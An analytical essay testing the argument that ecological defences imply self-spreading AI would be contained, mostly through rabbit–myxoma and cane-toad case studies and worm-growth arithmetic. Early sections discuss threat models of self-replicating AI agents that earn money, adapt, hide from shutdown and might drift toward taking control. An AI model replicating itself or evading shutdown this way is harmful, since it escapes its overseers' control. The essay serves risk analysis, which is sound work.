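# Do ecosystems' defences against new replicators give us reason to expect that self-spreading AI will be contained?

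## The argument from ecological defences and how to test it

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself which can make further copies. Bacteria, viruses, fungi and rabbits all qualify, and so does a computer worm, which is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without a person's help. The biologist Richard Dawkins made the word popular with *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He used it more loosely, for "any entity in the universe of which copies are made", a phrase that Turtel quotes in *Darwin's LLMs*, an essay on AI and natural selection. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of containment, because it excludes things that are copied but cannot spread on their own, such as a photocopied page.

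No replicator multiplies for ever. Some run out of hosts, food or room. Others meet a counter-adaptation, which is a change in hosts, rivals, predators or defenders that reduces the replicator's spread or the harm it does. Counter-adaptations can evolve, as when the few animals that resist a disease survive it and breed, or people can design them, as when a software company issues a patch to close a known vulnerability. Growth levels off in both cases, so it is easy to mistake a replicator that has run out of resources, like a fire that has burned the whole forest, for one that has been stopped by a defence.

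In laboratory tests in 2025 and 2026, AI agents (language models joined to software that lets them take actions over many steps) copied themselves onto new machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) suggests that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. Some people expect defenders to contain such agents because living things have kept coping with new pests and plagues throughout the history of life.

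### The premises, and who holds them

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. New replicators have always met counter-adaptation.
2. The counter-adaptation came in time.
3. Self-spreading AI is similar enough to earlier replicators for the same thing to happen again.
4. Therefore defences will contain self-spreading AI too.

This is a composite. Several writers hold parts of it, and none of them puts all the parts together in this form.

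The philosopher Maarten Boudry comes closest to making this argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which mainly argues that today's AI systems resemble domesticated animals because people decide which ones get copied. But Boudry finds it plausible that some systems will one day go feral, by accident or malice, and reproduce with nobody supervising them. Boudry expects this to start an arms race like the one against computer viruses. A new virus has a head start because nobody recognises it yet, but defenders update their protection "long before every computer in the world is infected", and decades of this have produced no true catastrophe. Boudry expects the same with feral AI, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt it down, and adds that in ecology "parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction" and predators rarely kill off all their prey.

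Boudry concedes in a footnote that humans are an exception to that generalisation, because they drove several species of large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene. Boudry explains this by saying that a clever species with good tools was competing against big, dumb animals, whereas feral AI would have to compete with tame AI. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what defenders will have available, and the history of parasites and predators provides no evidence for it. The exception deserves more prominence than a footnote because, if the newcomer might be cleverer than its hosts, any reassurance has to come from a forecast about engineering.

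People took comfort from the record against computer viruses before language models existed. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil found "some level of comfort" in the relative success against software viruses, which are non-biological self-replicators. Kurzweil also called for continual work on defences, so the comfort depended on someone doing that work. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, reports that worms that swept the whole internet were common until the 2010s and then declined, partly because patches arrived sooner, detection improved and some software became harder to exploit. Rohlf expects AI to help defenders a good deal and attackers only a little. But Rohlf also attributes the decline to attackers coming to prefer stealth and to the vulnerabilities that worms depend on becoming valuable for espionage. These causes have little to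 do with defence, so the fall in outbreaks is weaker evidence that defences work than it looks.

Turtel accepts that outbreaks provoke defences but argues that the outcome depends on when the AI escapes. An early escape, while AI still relies on people for its hardware, might prompt them to build detectors and "digital antibodies" while they still have the advantage. The worst case is a late escape, after AI has stopped needing people and before anyone has built such defences. On this account, a well-timed scare can trigger counter-adaptation, but it isn't guaranteed to happen.

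The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that AI is similar enough to earlier replicators for the argument to hold. In a notice about their work, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that an organism has to wait for a random mutation to produce something useful, while evolvable AI could pass on traits it had acquired and even improve itself by design. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 essay, draws a similar contrast with past computer viruses, since a self-copying AI would be an adaptive system that works much faster than a lone human programmer. Both points are about the replicator's speed. Defenders with AI tools can also redesign things quickly, so the premise that AI is similar enough fails only if the gap in speed between replicators and defenders widens.

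Others doubt that a defence would come in time. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, argues that if a graphics processor costs a dollar an hour and an AI agent can reliably earn that much by itself, the agent can pay to keep itself running, and something like exponential growth can begin. If the agent can also adapt and hide, the essay argues, shutting down the big cloud providers would not eliminate it, because it could spread again from any one place where it survived. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that once an AI replicates reliably, switching off servers no longer works as a safeguard. Nobody has yet observed such a system in the wild, and the Paris essay grants that society could probably stop the early, clumsy versions.

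Defences may also breed replicators that are harder to control. Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's argument that any control that is less than fully effective selects for whatever can get round it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and concludes that feral AI would be very hard to stamp out completely. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add a precautionary argument that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society. This shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who would rather wait, but leaves open whether defences would in fact fail. They also say that scientists knew every conceivable route to a new animal-borne disease before COVID-19, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes, but this knowledge had not led to such regulation.

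### Three things that "contained" can mean

Much of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "contained", which can mean that the ecosystem survives, that the replicator stops growing, or that the losses are tolerable. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is that the ecosystem survives. A forest can lose its most common tree species and still be a forest. Boudry's observation that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction supports only this claim, which is compatible with the death of nearly every individual host.

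A replicator that stops growing may vanish, but this is rare. Centuries of effort have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, points out. More often the replicator becomes endemic, meaning permanently present at a roughly stable level. Boudry, the optimist, and the more pessimistic Paris essay both expect self-spreading AI to persist. Boudry expects a permanent arms race with feral AI, and the Paris essay expects the number of copies to level off at something "like an endemic virus". They disagree about what would follow. The Paris essay argues that selection would push a population nobody can remove towards taking control, and it gives a 60% probability of an irreversible process and gradual loss of control if the AI can fully adapt. Boudry sees no reason for either side ever to win.

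Whether the losses are tolerable depends on who bears them and what they are compared with. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) puts the damage from ordinary break-ins to computer systems at trillions of dollars a year and calls it "largely manageable". That may be fair for the world economy, but perhaps not for a hospital that has lost its records. Even optimists such as Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept, in *The Selfish Machine*, that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

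### The view from the survivors' side

The premise that defences came in time is also hard to check, because only survivors can check it. If a new replicator had once destroyed all life on Earth, nobody would be here to record it. People can only study histories in which observers survived, so they would find no such disaster in the record whether such disasters are almost impossible or have merely not happened so far.

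*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes from this that people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from how often it has happened will systematically underestimate the risk if the catastrophe destroys observers. Its examples are asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but the reasoning would apply equally to a plague. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that some histories are unobservable but disputes that this distorts the estimate.

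Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the living world has met fifty new replicators. One hypothesis is that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out all observers, and another is that each had a 1 in 10 chance. The probability of surviving all fifty is about 95% on the first hypothesis and about 0.5% on the second. Someone who treats survival as ordinary evidence will therefore shift the odds by a factor of about 185 towards the first, but someone who reasons that any observer was bound to look back on a history of survival will not shift them at all. They disagree about whether an observer's own existence counts as evidence, because it might not have come about, or must be taken as given, because no one could ask the question otherwise.

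We can leave this puzzle unsolved for most of the concrete cases, because the loss of a frog species or a company's network does not remove the people who would record it. Ordinary survivorship bias is a bigger problem. There are no case studies of species that died out before any naturalist described them, and biologists today can only visit ecosystems that survived their earlier invaders. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers seldom study a replicator that dies out after three generations, and the famous cases are famous because something spread. We therefore can't estimate the probability of containment by counting cases. We can still use them to test the claim that defences always work in time, since one clear counterexample would refute it, and to learn what a defence's speed depended on.

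### Measuring the race

Whether a defence comes in time depends on how fast the replicator spreads and how fast the defence responds. An unhindered replicator grows exponentially, which means its population multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If the population doubles every *T* days (its doubling time), one copy becomes 2^(*t*/*T*) copies after *t* days.

The curve bends once vulnerable hosts become scarce, because more and more attempts land on hosts that already carry a copy. The simplest description of this is logistic growth. Starting from one infected host among *N* vulnerable ones, the number infected after *t* days is

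*I*(*t*) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*T*)).

Early on this is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. Later it levels off at *N*.

Suppose a million computers share the same unpatched flaw, and a worm starts on one of them and doubles daily. If a defence arrives after ten days, about 1,000 machines (0.1%) are already infected. If it arrives after twenty days, about half are. Doubling the response lag, which is the time from a replicator's first spread to a defence that works on a large scale, therefore makes the damage about 500 times greater. If the worm doubles every six hours instead, it reaches half of the machines on day five, and a defence that arrives on day ten protects almost none of them.

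| Days since the first copy | Infected machines, doubling daily | Infected machines, doubling every six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | about 512,000 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | practically all |
| 15 | about 32,000 | all |
| 20 | about 512,000 | all |

So the harm a response lag allows depends on how many doublings fit into it. Ten doublings leave this network nearly intact, but twenty infect half of it. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, it would take about two months to reach half of a million hosts. Having a billion hosts instead of a million would give defenders only ten more doublings. The spread also begins with the first copy, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If the daily-doubling worm goes unseen until it is on one machine in a hundred, more than thirteen days have passed, and less than a week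 remains before it holds half the network.

The example makes the defence look too strong because it assumes a remedy that reaches every machine at once and never fails. Real remedies reach hosts one at a time while the replicator is still spreading. But the example also makes containment look too hard, because it treats every machine as equally easy for the replicator to reach, when real networks and landscapes have barriers.

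A defence can contain a replicator without protecting every host, which is probably the strongest point in the argument's favour. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects. The infection grows when this number is above one and shrinks when it is below one. If a share *p* of hosts is immune, and contacts fall evenly on all hosts, the same share of attempted infections fails and the reproduction number drops to *R*(1 − *p*). This is below one when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*, which means immunity in more than half of hosts for an *R* of 2, three-quarters for an *R* of 4, and nine-tenths for an *R* of 10. Immune hosts therefore protect the rest, but the more infectious the replicator is, the fewer hosts can go without immunity.

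*R* does not measure how quickly an infection spreads. Two infections may each pass to two new hosts, one within an hour and the other within a month. Containing either one requires the same share of hosts to be immune, but the faster infection leaves much less time to reach that share.

Defenders can also lower *R* by shortening the time for which each host stays infectious. In the logistic example no machine ever recovers, so an infected machine can spread the worm indefinitely. Suppose instead that owners clean their machines. A worm that doubles daily without cleaning causes about 0.69 new infections per infected machine per day. If machines stay infected for one day on average, *R* is about 0.7 and the outbreak dies out even if no machine is patched. If they stay infected for three days, *R* is about 2.1 and the outbreak continues. Cleaned but unpatched machines can catch the worm again,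 so the worm eventually settles at the level where new infections balance cleanings. In this simple model that level is again 1 − 1/*R*. With *R* at 2.1, the worm stops growing and the network still exists, but about 52% of all machines are infected at any moment.

### Four questions for every case

A fair test of the argument needs the same measurements from a rabbit disease as from a worm or a self-copying AI agent.

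1. How fast did the replicator spread? The doubling time is the best answer where anyone has measured it. Elsewhere the distance covered or the share of hosts infected by a given date has to serve.

2. How fast did a defence arise? The relevant date is when it worked on a large scale. The first resistant animal or the first available patch can precede that by years.

3. Who or what produced the defence? A naive host is one with no evolutionary or practical experience of the replicator it meets, and a naive population that has to evolve resistance does so over generations, largely through the deaths of those without it. Designed defences can skip the generations. They also make a case evidence about laboratories, companies and governments, which have no counterpart in most ecosystems.

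4. What losses came first? Resistance that spreads after nearly all the hosts have died is still a counter-adaptation, and it still lets the ecosystem survive. Only a record of the earlier losses can tell whether anyone would call the outcome tolerable.

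## Rabbits and the myxoma virus in Australia

Wild rabbits in Australia are one of the strongest cases for the argument from ecological defences. Within about ten years, they evolved substantial resistance to a virus that at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Nobody designed this resistance, and people kept releasing the virus while the rabbits were evolving it. But the rabbits were themselves a newly arrived replicator, and nothing had stopped them in the ninety years before the virus was released.

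### The rabbit invasion

Settlers brought domestic rabbits to Australia from 1788 onwards, but they spread only locally. The invasion began in 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen wild rabbits from Britain near Geelong, in Victoria, for hunting. The mild winters let them breed all year round, and according to *Rooting Out Invasive Species* there were millions within a decade. Growing from 24 rabbits to a million in that time takes about fifteen doublings, or one roughly every eight months. Within fifty years rabbits lived across most of the continent, stripping the slow-growing native plants and leaving the soil to erode. Nobody counted them, but Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, think there were probably hundreds of millions by 1950, and perhaps ten times as many.

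Australia had predators that ate rabbits. Accounts from before 1870 describe quolls, small marsupial carnivores, hindering the rabbits' spread on the mainland, but colonists were exterminating quolls to protect their chickens. Cats had spread through 90% of the continent by the late nineteenth century, according to *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia*, and settlers came to value them as predators of rabbits, yet the rabbits kept spreading. The European rabbit flea, which carries disease between rabbits, had not arrived with them. Between 1901 and 1907 Western Australia built more than 3,200 kilometres of fences, which *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* lists among the failed attempts at control. The first response that worked on a large scale was another replicator, the myxoma virus, which came 91 years after Austin's release.

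### A virus that seemed to have failed

Myxoma virus comes from the tapeti, a South American forest rabbit, in which it causes a harmless skin tumour. The virus's proteins suppress the immune response around the tumour, which lets the virus persist there for weeks. In the European rabbit, which did not evolve with the virus, the same proteins cripple the whole immune system and cause a lethal disease, myxomatosis. Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* that the released strain killed 99.8% of infected rabbits.

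Early field releases, before the Second World War, died out in dry country that had no mosquitoes to carry the virus. Between March and November 1950, scientists infected wild rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley, in the south-east, but the disease spread poorly and appeared to die out again. It reappeared in December, after floods had let mosquitoes breed across normally dry country. By the following April the virus had spread through much of south-eastern Australia, probably with help from landholders who moved sick rabbits. The reproduction number depends on the surroundings as well as on the replicator, so a string of failed outbreaks is weak evidence that the next one will fail.

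Nobody measured the virus's doubling time, but we can estimate it roughly from the death toll. Field workers at the time guessed that the first summer's epidemic killed tens of millions of rabbits, though they warned that they had little basis for the number. If ten infected rabbits started the epidemic and ten million died in four months, cases doubled about every six days. A rabbit generation in Australia takes about a year, which is long enough for some sixty doublings at that rate, so inherited resistance could not have stopped the first wave.

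The outbreak ended because cooler weather reduced the number of mosquitoes and there were few rabbits left to infect. Some places lost 99% to 100% of their rabbits. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, where the first outbreak came a year later, only 22% of the survivors had antibodies to the virus. The other 78% had apparently survived because they happened not to catch it, not because they were resistant.

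### Why milder strains took over

The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues at the Australian National University could track changes in both the virus and the wild rabbits because they had stocks of the original virus and laboratory rabbits of the same species whose ancestors had never been exposed to it. To measure a strain's virulence, they gave a low dose to five or six laboratory rabbits and recorded how many died and how quickly. They sorted strains into five grades. Grade 1, which included the released strain, killed nearly every rabbit within about thirteen days, while grade 5 killed fewer than half.

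Within two years, slightly milder strains dominated in the field, even though people were still releasing the original strain. These milder strains killed 90% to 99% of rabbits that had not been selected for resistance. For the next thirty years, most strains were of grade 3, with a death rate of 70% to 95%.

The milder strains spread better because they kept infectious rabbits alive for longer. The virus does not multiply inside a mosquito but sticks to its mouthparts when it probes infected skin, so a rabbit passes the virus on only while the rabbit is alive and its skin holds plenty of virus. The original strain reached that level fast but killed in 10 to 12 days. Suppose, for illustration, that a rabbit's skin becomes infectious on day 7. A rabbit that dies on day 11 then spreads the virus for 4 days, and one that dies on day 23 spreads it for 16. If insects bite both equally often, the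 slower strain reaches four times as many new hosts. Very mild strains spread poorly because the rabbit's immune system clears them from the skin too soon.

In experiments where mosquitoes spread the virus between laboratory rabbits, grade 4 strains, which kill 50% to 70% of infected laboratory rabbits, transmitted best. The more virulent grade 3 strains nevertheless remained the most common in the wild. Kerr and colleagues attribute this to the growing resistance of wild rabbits, because resistant rabbits get milder infections and only a more virulent strain keeps their skin infectious for long.

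When researchers tested fleas from infected wild rabbits, the best sources of virus were rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died, while those that recovered were poor sources. Myxomatosis therefore doesn't support the claim that diseases evolve towards harmlessness, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The trade-off limits virulence only where harming the host cuts transmission short. It doesn't limit a replicator that does its damage after it has spread to other hosts, or one that spreads just as well from a ruined host.

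### How quickly the rabbits became resistant

Marshall and Fenner tested whether the rabbits were changing too in *Studies in the epidemiology of infectious myxomatosis of rabbits*. They caught young wild rabbits in places that had been through different numbers of epidemics, raised them in the laboratory to the age of four months, by which time any antibodies from their mothers had gone, and infected them with a standard strain called KM13. This strain kills nearly 90% of unselected rabbits, so differences between groups could show, whereas the original strain might have killed almost all of them regardless. Marshall and Douglas (1961) extended the series in a later part of the same *Studies*. The results from Lake Urana, where almost every rabbit caught the virus each summer, were as follows.

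| Year of capture | Epidemics their ancestors had faced | Rabbits tested | Died from KM13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rabbits, for comparison | 0 | 93 | 89% |
| 1953 | 2 | 41 | 88% |
| 1954 | 3 | 116 | 80% |
| 1955 | 4 | 31 | 45% |
| 1956 | 5 | 35 | 54% |
| 1958 | 7 | 142 | 26% |

The 1955 and 1956 groups were small, so the apparent setback between them may be due to chance. Even so, a fall from about 90% to 26% in seven generations is very fast.

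The rabbits' resistance helped less against the original strain. Marshall and Douglas also gave that strain to wild rabbits from two districts in Victoria that had experienced about six epidemics, and 86% of one group and 90% of the other died, down from 99.8%. With resistance alone, most infected rabbits would still have died. Deaths in the field fell because the rabbits and the virus changed at the same time, and the milder strains helped resistance spread by leaving more survivors to breed.

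Resistance also varied from place to place. At Maryvale station, where fewer rabbits caught the virus each year, KM13 killed 70% of the rabbits tested in 1956 and again in 1957.

### Resistance that was already there

The rabbits' resistance came mostly from standing genetic variation, meaning inherited differences that existed before the virus arrived, rather than from new mutations. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues showed this in *Parallel adaptation of rabbit populations to myxoma virus* (2019) by comparing modern rabbits with museum specimens collected between 1856 and 1956. They sequenced the protein-coding genes of 152 rabbits from Australia, France and Britain, where resistance had evolved separately.

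For each country, the researchers listed the thousand genetic variants whose frequency had changed most. Ninety-two appeared on more than one list, and in 87 of these cases the same version had become more common in each country. A fuller statistical analysis found 193 variants whose frequency had changed too much to be explained by chance, and 93% of them were already present in at least one of the historical populations. Rabbits had carried this variation from continental Europe to Britain by the thirteenth century, and from Britain to Australia in 1859.

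No single gene made rabbits resistant, and the effects of individual genes seem to be modest. Only three of the 193 favoured variants had completely replaced the alternatives. Alves and colleagues made two versions of an antiviral protein, interferon, and tested them in rabbit cells. Neither version slowed the fully virulent virus, but the version that had become more common in wild rabbits worked better against a weakened virus. Another lethal rabbit virus, which reached Europe in the 1980s and Australia in 1995, could have caused some of the genetic changes, so the researchers examined four immune-related variants in rabbits from around the time it arrived. Selection on two of them had been stronger before the virus arrived, which fits myxomatosis as the cause.

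The rabbits' large numbers also helped them adapt. A population crash can destroy the genetic variation a species needs to adapt, but Alves and colleagues calculate that even a 99% fall lasting 65 generations would have removed only about 0.35% of the rabbits' genetic diversity. Hosts that are less numerous, or that lack useful variants to begin with, may not adapt in time, and some, such as the American chestnut, did not.

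### The virus regained its virulence

In 1965 Fenner and the biologist Francis Ratcliffe predicted that resistant rabbits would favour more virulent strains. Ross and Sanders cite early support from Victoria in *Changes in the virulence of myxoma virus strains in Britain*. Strains collected there between 1970 and 1974 were more virulent in an area with very resistant rabbits than in areas with less resistant ones. The same trade-off explains this. Resistant rabbits still catch the virus but suppress it sooner, so strains that overcome the immune response for longer get passed on more often.

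Peter Kerr and his colleagues later infected laboratory rabbits that had not been selected for resistance with strains from the 1950s and the 1990s (*Next step in the ongoing arms race*, 2017). Most of the 1990s strains caused a lethal collapse of the immune system, similar to septic shock, which the 1950s strains had not. Some killed faster than the strain released in 1950. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues then tested five strains collected in 2012 (*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, 2022). Three of them killed every susceptible rabbit within thirteen days, although one of the others was much milder. Strains from Britain had evolved to cause a similar disease through almost entirely different mutations, so the virus evidently has many genetic routes back to high virulence.

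These experiments measure the virus's effect on rabbits without resistance, and wild rabbits fare better. Rabbit Free Australia, which campaigns against rabbits, reports that myxomatosis still kills around half of the adults it infects. The current balance between the virus and wild rabbits is hard to tell because, by 2023, nobody had tested the resistance of wild Australian rabbits for almost thirty years (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023, *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*).

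Cooke and colleagues also doubt that the contest was a simple arms race in which each side's gains drove the other's. They put the results of 37 older infection trials on a common scale and found that the rabbits' resistance rose quickly for ten years, barely changed for the next ten to fifteen, and then rose again after people introduced European rabbit fleas to help spread the virus. They suggest that food shortages contributed to the pause. After the first epidemics, the few survivors had plenty to eat and raised many resistant young, but once rabbits were numerous again, some that recovered from the disease starved before they could breed.

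A deadlier outbreak does not necessarily produce resistance faster. Resistance built up more slowly in Britain, where fleas spread the virus from the start, than in Australia. Cooke and colleagues think that so few infected rabbits survived in Britain that most of the next generation came from rabbits that had avoided infection, which had no particular resistance to pass on.

### What the rabbits lost first

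Australia's rabbit population fell by more than 90% before resistance to the virus became common, which took about seven generations at Lake Urana. The population had still not recovered by the early 1990s, well after resistance had spread, when it was perhaps 5% of its former size in farming country and 25% in the drier rangelands.

In Europe, the virus escaped in 1952 from a French estate whose owner had infected two wild rabbits to reduce the rabbit population. Despite strenuous efforts to control it and a vaccine made from a related virus, it killed 90% to 95% of the wild rabbits in France and about 99% of those in Britain. It has since spread to other hosts, which the rabbits' resistance does not protect. A new strain caused a large outbreak among Iberian hares in Spain in 2018, according to *Identification and Characterisation of a Myxoma Virus Detected in the Italian Hare*.

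Of the three meanings of "contained", this case firmly supports only the survival of the ecosystem and, here, of the host species. The virus did stop growing, but it became endemic, and its virulence later rose again. Most of the rabbits died before the population became resistant, but farmers found these losses more than tolerable because they wanted fewer rabbits. Cooke and colleagues value the biological control of rabbits at well over a billion Australian dollars a year to the country's rural economy.

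## Cane toads, and the wider record of invasive species

Cane toads in Australia are a less comforting case than rabbits and the myxoma virus. Some native predators adapted to the toads within decades, but their adaptations protect the predators without slowing the toads. The toads are still spreading more than ninety years after people released them.

The cane toad is a large, poisonous amphibian from South America. In the 1930s beetles were damaging Queensland's sugar cane, and the available insecticides were dangerous. Reports from Hawaii suggested that toads raised cane yields there by eating beetles, so Reginald Mungomery, a government scientist, brought 101 of them to Australia in 1935, according to Cane Toads in Oz, the website of the biologist Richard Shine's research team. By 1937 people had released toads along 1,200 kilometres of coast, but the toads failed to control the beetles.

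### A front that sped up

The spread of cane toads is unusually well documented because the public watches for them and reports sightings. Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *A Toad More Traveled*, used 1,911 records to map the edge of the toads' range for every year from 1935 to 2006, when it covered about 1.2 million square kilometres. Freeland and Martin (1985), in *The Rate of Range Expansion by Bufo marinus in Northern Australia, 1980-84*, had earlier measured the toads' westward advance. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, found that the front was moving about five times as fast near Darwin as it had in the early decades.

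| Period | Place | Advance per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | Queensland | about 10 km | Phillips and colleagues |
| 1980 to 1984 | West from near Burketown, Queensland | 27 km | Freeland and Martin |
| Early 2000s | Western part of the Northern Territory | up to 60 km | Urban and colleagues |
| Recent years | Tropical north-west | 40 to 60 km | Cane Toads in Oz |
| Recent years | New South Wales coast | 2 to 3 km | Cane Toads in Oz |

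When an invasion front advances at a steady speed, the occupied area grows with the square of the time. Toads spreading this way would double their ten-year area after about fourteen years and quadruple it after twenty. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. Defenders therefore have more time against a replicator that has to cross the land between its hosts than against one that can reach distant hosts directly. Because the toads' front accelerated, defenders had less of this extra time.

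Part of the acceleration is evolutionary. In each generation, only the toads that have travelled farthest are at the front, so they mostly breed with one another, and their offspring inherit the tendency to travel far. Biologists call this spatial sorting. It can speed up an invasion even if fast toads leave no more offspring than slow ones, because the fast ones still end up breeding together.

Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, pooled 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads from French Guiana, Hawaii and Australia. As the invasion crossed tropical Australia, the distance a toad moved per day rose from about 20 metres to about 200. Captive-raised offspring of Australian toads inherit dispersal behaviour to a significant degree, which suggests the change is genetic. Toads in Hawaii, where there was little empty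 habitat to move into, stayed as sedentary as those in South America.

It is less clear which changes in the toads' bodies made this possible. Phillips and colleagues measured toads for ten months as the front passed through a site 60 kilometres east of Darwin. The longest-legged toads arrived first, according to Ahlstrom's newspaper report on the study, *Toxic toads spread faster in Australia*. Later work complicated this. *It is lonely at the front* found that the toads' legs had become relatively shorter during the invasion, then longer again near the front. *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, by Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, found that toads from the front had more endurance than others but were no faster.

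The landscape also helped the toads spread. Urban and colleagues found that temperature, elevation, roads and other local conditions could statistically account for about 73% of the variation in the front's speed. But toads in the Northern Territory advanced faster than those conditions predicted, and evolved changes are the most likely explanation there.

*Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses*, a 2026 genetic study, points out that the toads' spread accelerated into dry country despite their low genetic diversity. They descend from 101 animals, whereas the rabbits' resistance to myxoma came from a large stock of inherited variation. A replicator may therefore still evolve when its founding population is small.

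Speed does have a drawback. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads from one tropical site over the three years after the front reached it. Toads built for travel had smaller reproductive organs, and toads that travelled less but put more into breeding soon came to dominate. This drawback doesn't protect places the toads haven't reached yet, because the travellers arrive first and the breeders replace them later.

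### What the poison did

Cane toads do most of their damage when predators try to eat them. Glands behind the toad's head release bufadienolides, poisons that disrupt the heart. Australia has no native members of the toad family, so most of its predators evolved without exposure to these poisons. Many die within minutes of biting a toad.

Several large predators declined steeply after cane toads arrived. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier surveys in which the yellow-spotted monitor, a lizard up to two metres long, declined by more than 90%. Some populations of freshwater crocodile fell by more than 70%. Northern quolls, relatives of the marsupials that had once hindered the rabbits, disappeared from monitored parts of Kakadu National Park after toads reached it in the early 2000s. The evidence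 is weaker for snakes. Biologists consider at least 49 species vulnerable, but the reports of massive declines in the red-bellied black snake, the species they have studied most closely, are anecdotal.

Other predators coped from the start. The keelback, a frog-eating snake, tolerates the poison fairly well and is still common where toads live. Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues ask in *Adaptation or preadaptation* whether this tolerance came from ancestors in Asia, where toads are native, or from rapid evolution since 1935. Crocodile populations that seldom hunt on land also escaped large losses, at least at first. Cane Toads in Oz's *Evolution caused by cane toads* reports that toads have not driven any species to extinction. The toads have been contained in the weakest sense, which is that the ecosystem has survived them.

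The trade-off that favoured milder myxoma strains is largely missing for cane toads. A virus that kills its rabbit too soon spreads less, but toads don't need living predators to spread. A toad that poisons a lizard usually dies too, but the toads around it then have one fewer predator.

### Snakes that stopped eating toads

The best evidence that native predators evolved defences comes from the red-bellied black snake, which eats mainly frogs and has very little resistance to toad poison. For *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator* (2006), Phillips and Shine caught twelve snakes from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and twelve from places that toads had not reached. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its main poison glands removed, three days apart and in random order. Every snake ate the frog. Six of the twelve snakes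 from toad-free places also ate the toad, but none of the snakes from places with toads did.

To measure resistance, the researchers timed 41 snakes swimming around a pool, gave them a non-lethal dose of toad poison, and timed them again. The poison slowed snakes from areas with toads less than snakes from areas without them. Among the snakes from areas with toads, resistance was higher where toads had been present longer, as one would expect if it had built up over generations.

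The snakes might instead have acquired these defences during their own lives, so Phillips and Shine tested whether captive snakes would do so. They fed each of sixteen snakes from toad-free areas a dead mouse or lizard laced with enough poison to slow the snake for more than a day. The snakes kept eating that kind of prey afterwards. In another trial, four doses of poison over several weeks did not make snakes more resistant. Both results suggest that the defences evolved, although the researchers did not breed the snakes to confirm that offspring inherit them.

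In *Adapting to an invasive species* (2004), Phillips and Shine had also reported a change in body shape. Black snakes in areas with cane toads have smaller heads for their body size, which prevents them from swallowing a toad big enough to kill them. Two snake species at low risk from toads showed no consistent change of this kind, so the cause is unlikely to be something that affected all snakes in the region.

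This took fewer than 23 snake generations, or under 70 years. As with the rabbits, useful variation probably existed already, since half of the snakes that had never met a toad refused to eat one. The toads also became smaller and less poisonous for their size the longer they had lived in an area.

But a snake that refuses to eat toads does nothing to reduce their population or their reproduction number. Its defence limits the harm to snakes and may even help the toads slightly. Rabbits that resisted myxoma, by contrast, gave the virus fewer chances to spread. Rapid adaptation is therefore evidence of containment only if it stops the replicator from spreading, unless "containment" just means that the hosts learned to live with it.

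### Eighty years without recovery

Yellow-spotted monitors had at least as much time to adapt as the snakes did, but their numbers showed no sign of recovery at most of the sites toads had invaded long ago. Pettit and colleagues found this by counting the lizards at 24 sites across the tropics, ranging from places toads had not reached to places toads had occupied for up to 80 years. The lizards can breed at one year old, so 80 years could span 80 generations, whereas rabbits at Lake Urana became substantially resistant to a standard strain of myxoma in seven.

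In the same study, Pettit and colleagues surveyed lace monitors, an even larger lizard, at 21 sites along the east coast and found that toads had made little difference to them. They suggest that food explains the contrast. Small mammals had already become scarce across the tropical north, so lizards there had fewer alternatives to toads. The study compares different places at one time instead of following the same places for 80 years, so other differences between the sites could have influenced the results.

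*Live Fast, Die Young* compares how the two species live. Yellow-spotted monitors live for about three to eight years in the wild and lace monitors for more than twenty. The yellow-spotted monitor declined more and recovered less, even though its shorter generations might be expected to help it adapt and recover sooner. Two species can't establish a general rule, but they show that a short generation time is not enough for a defence to develop quickly.

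### Teaching predators to avoid toads

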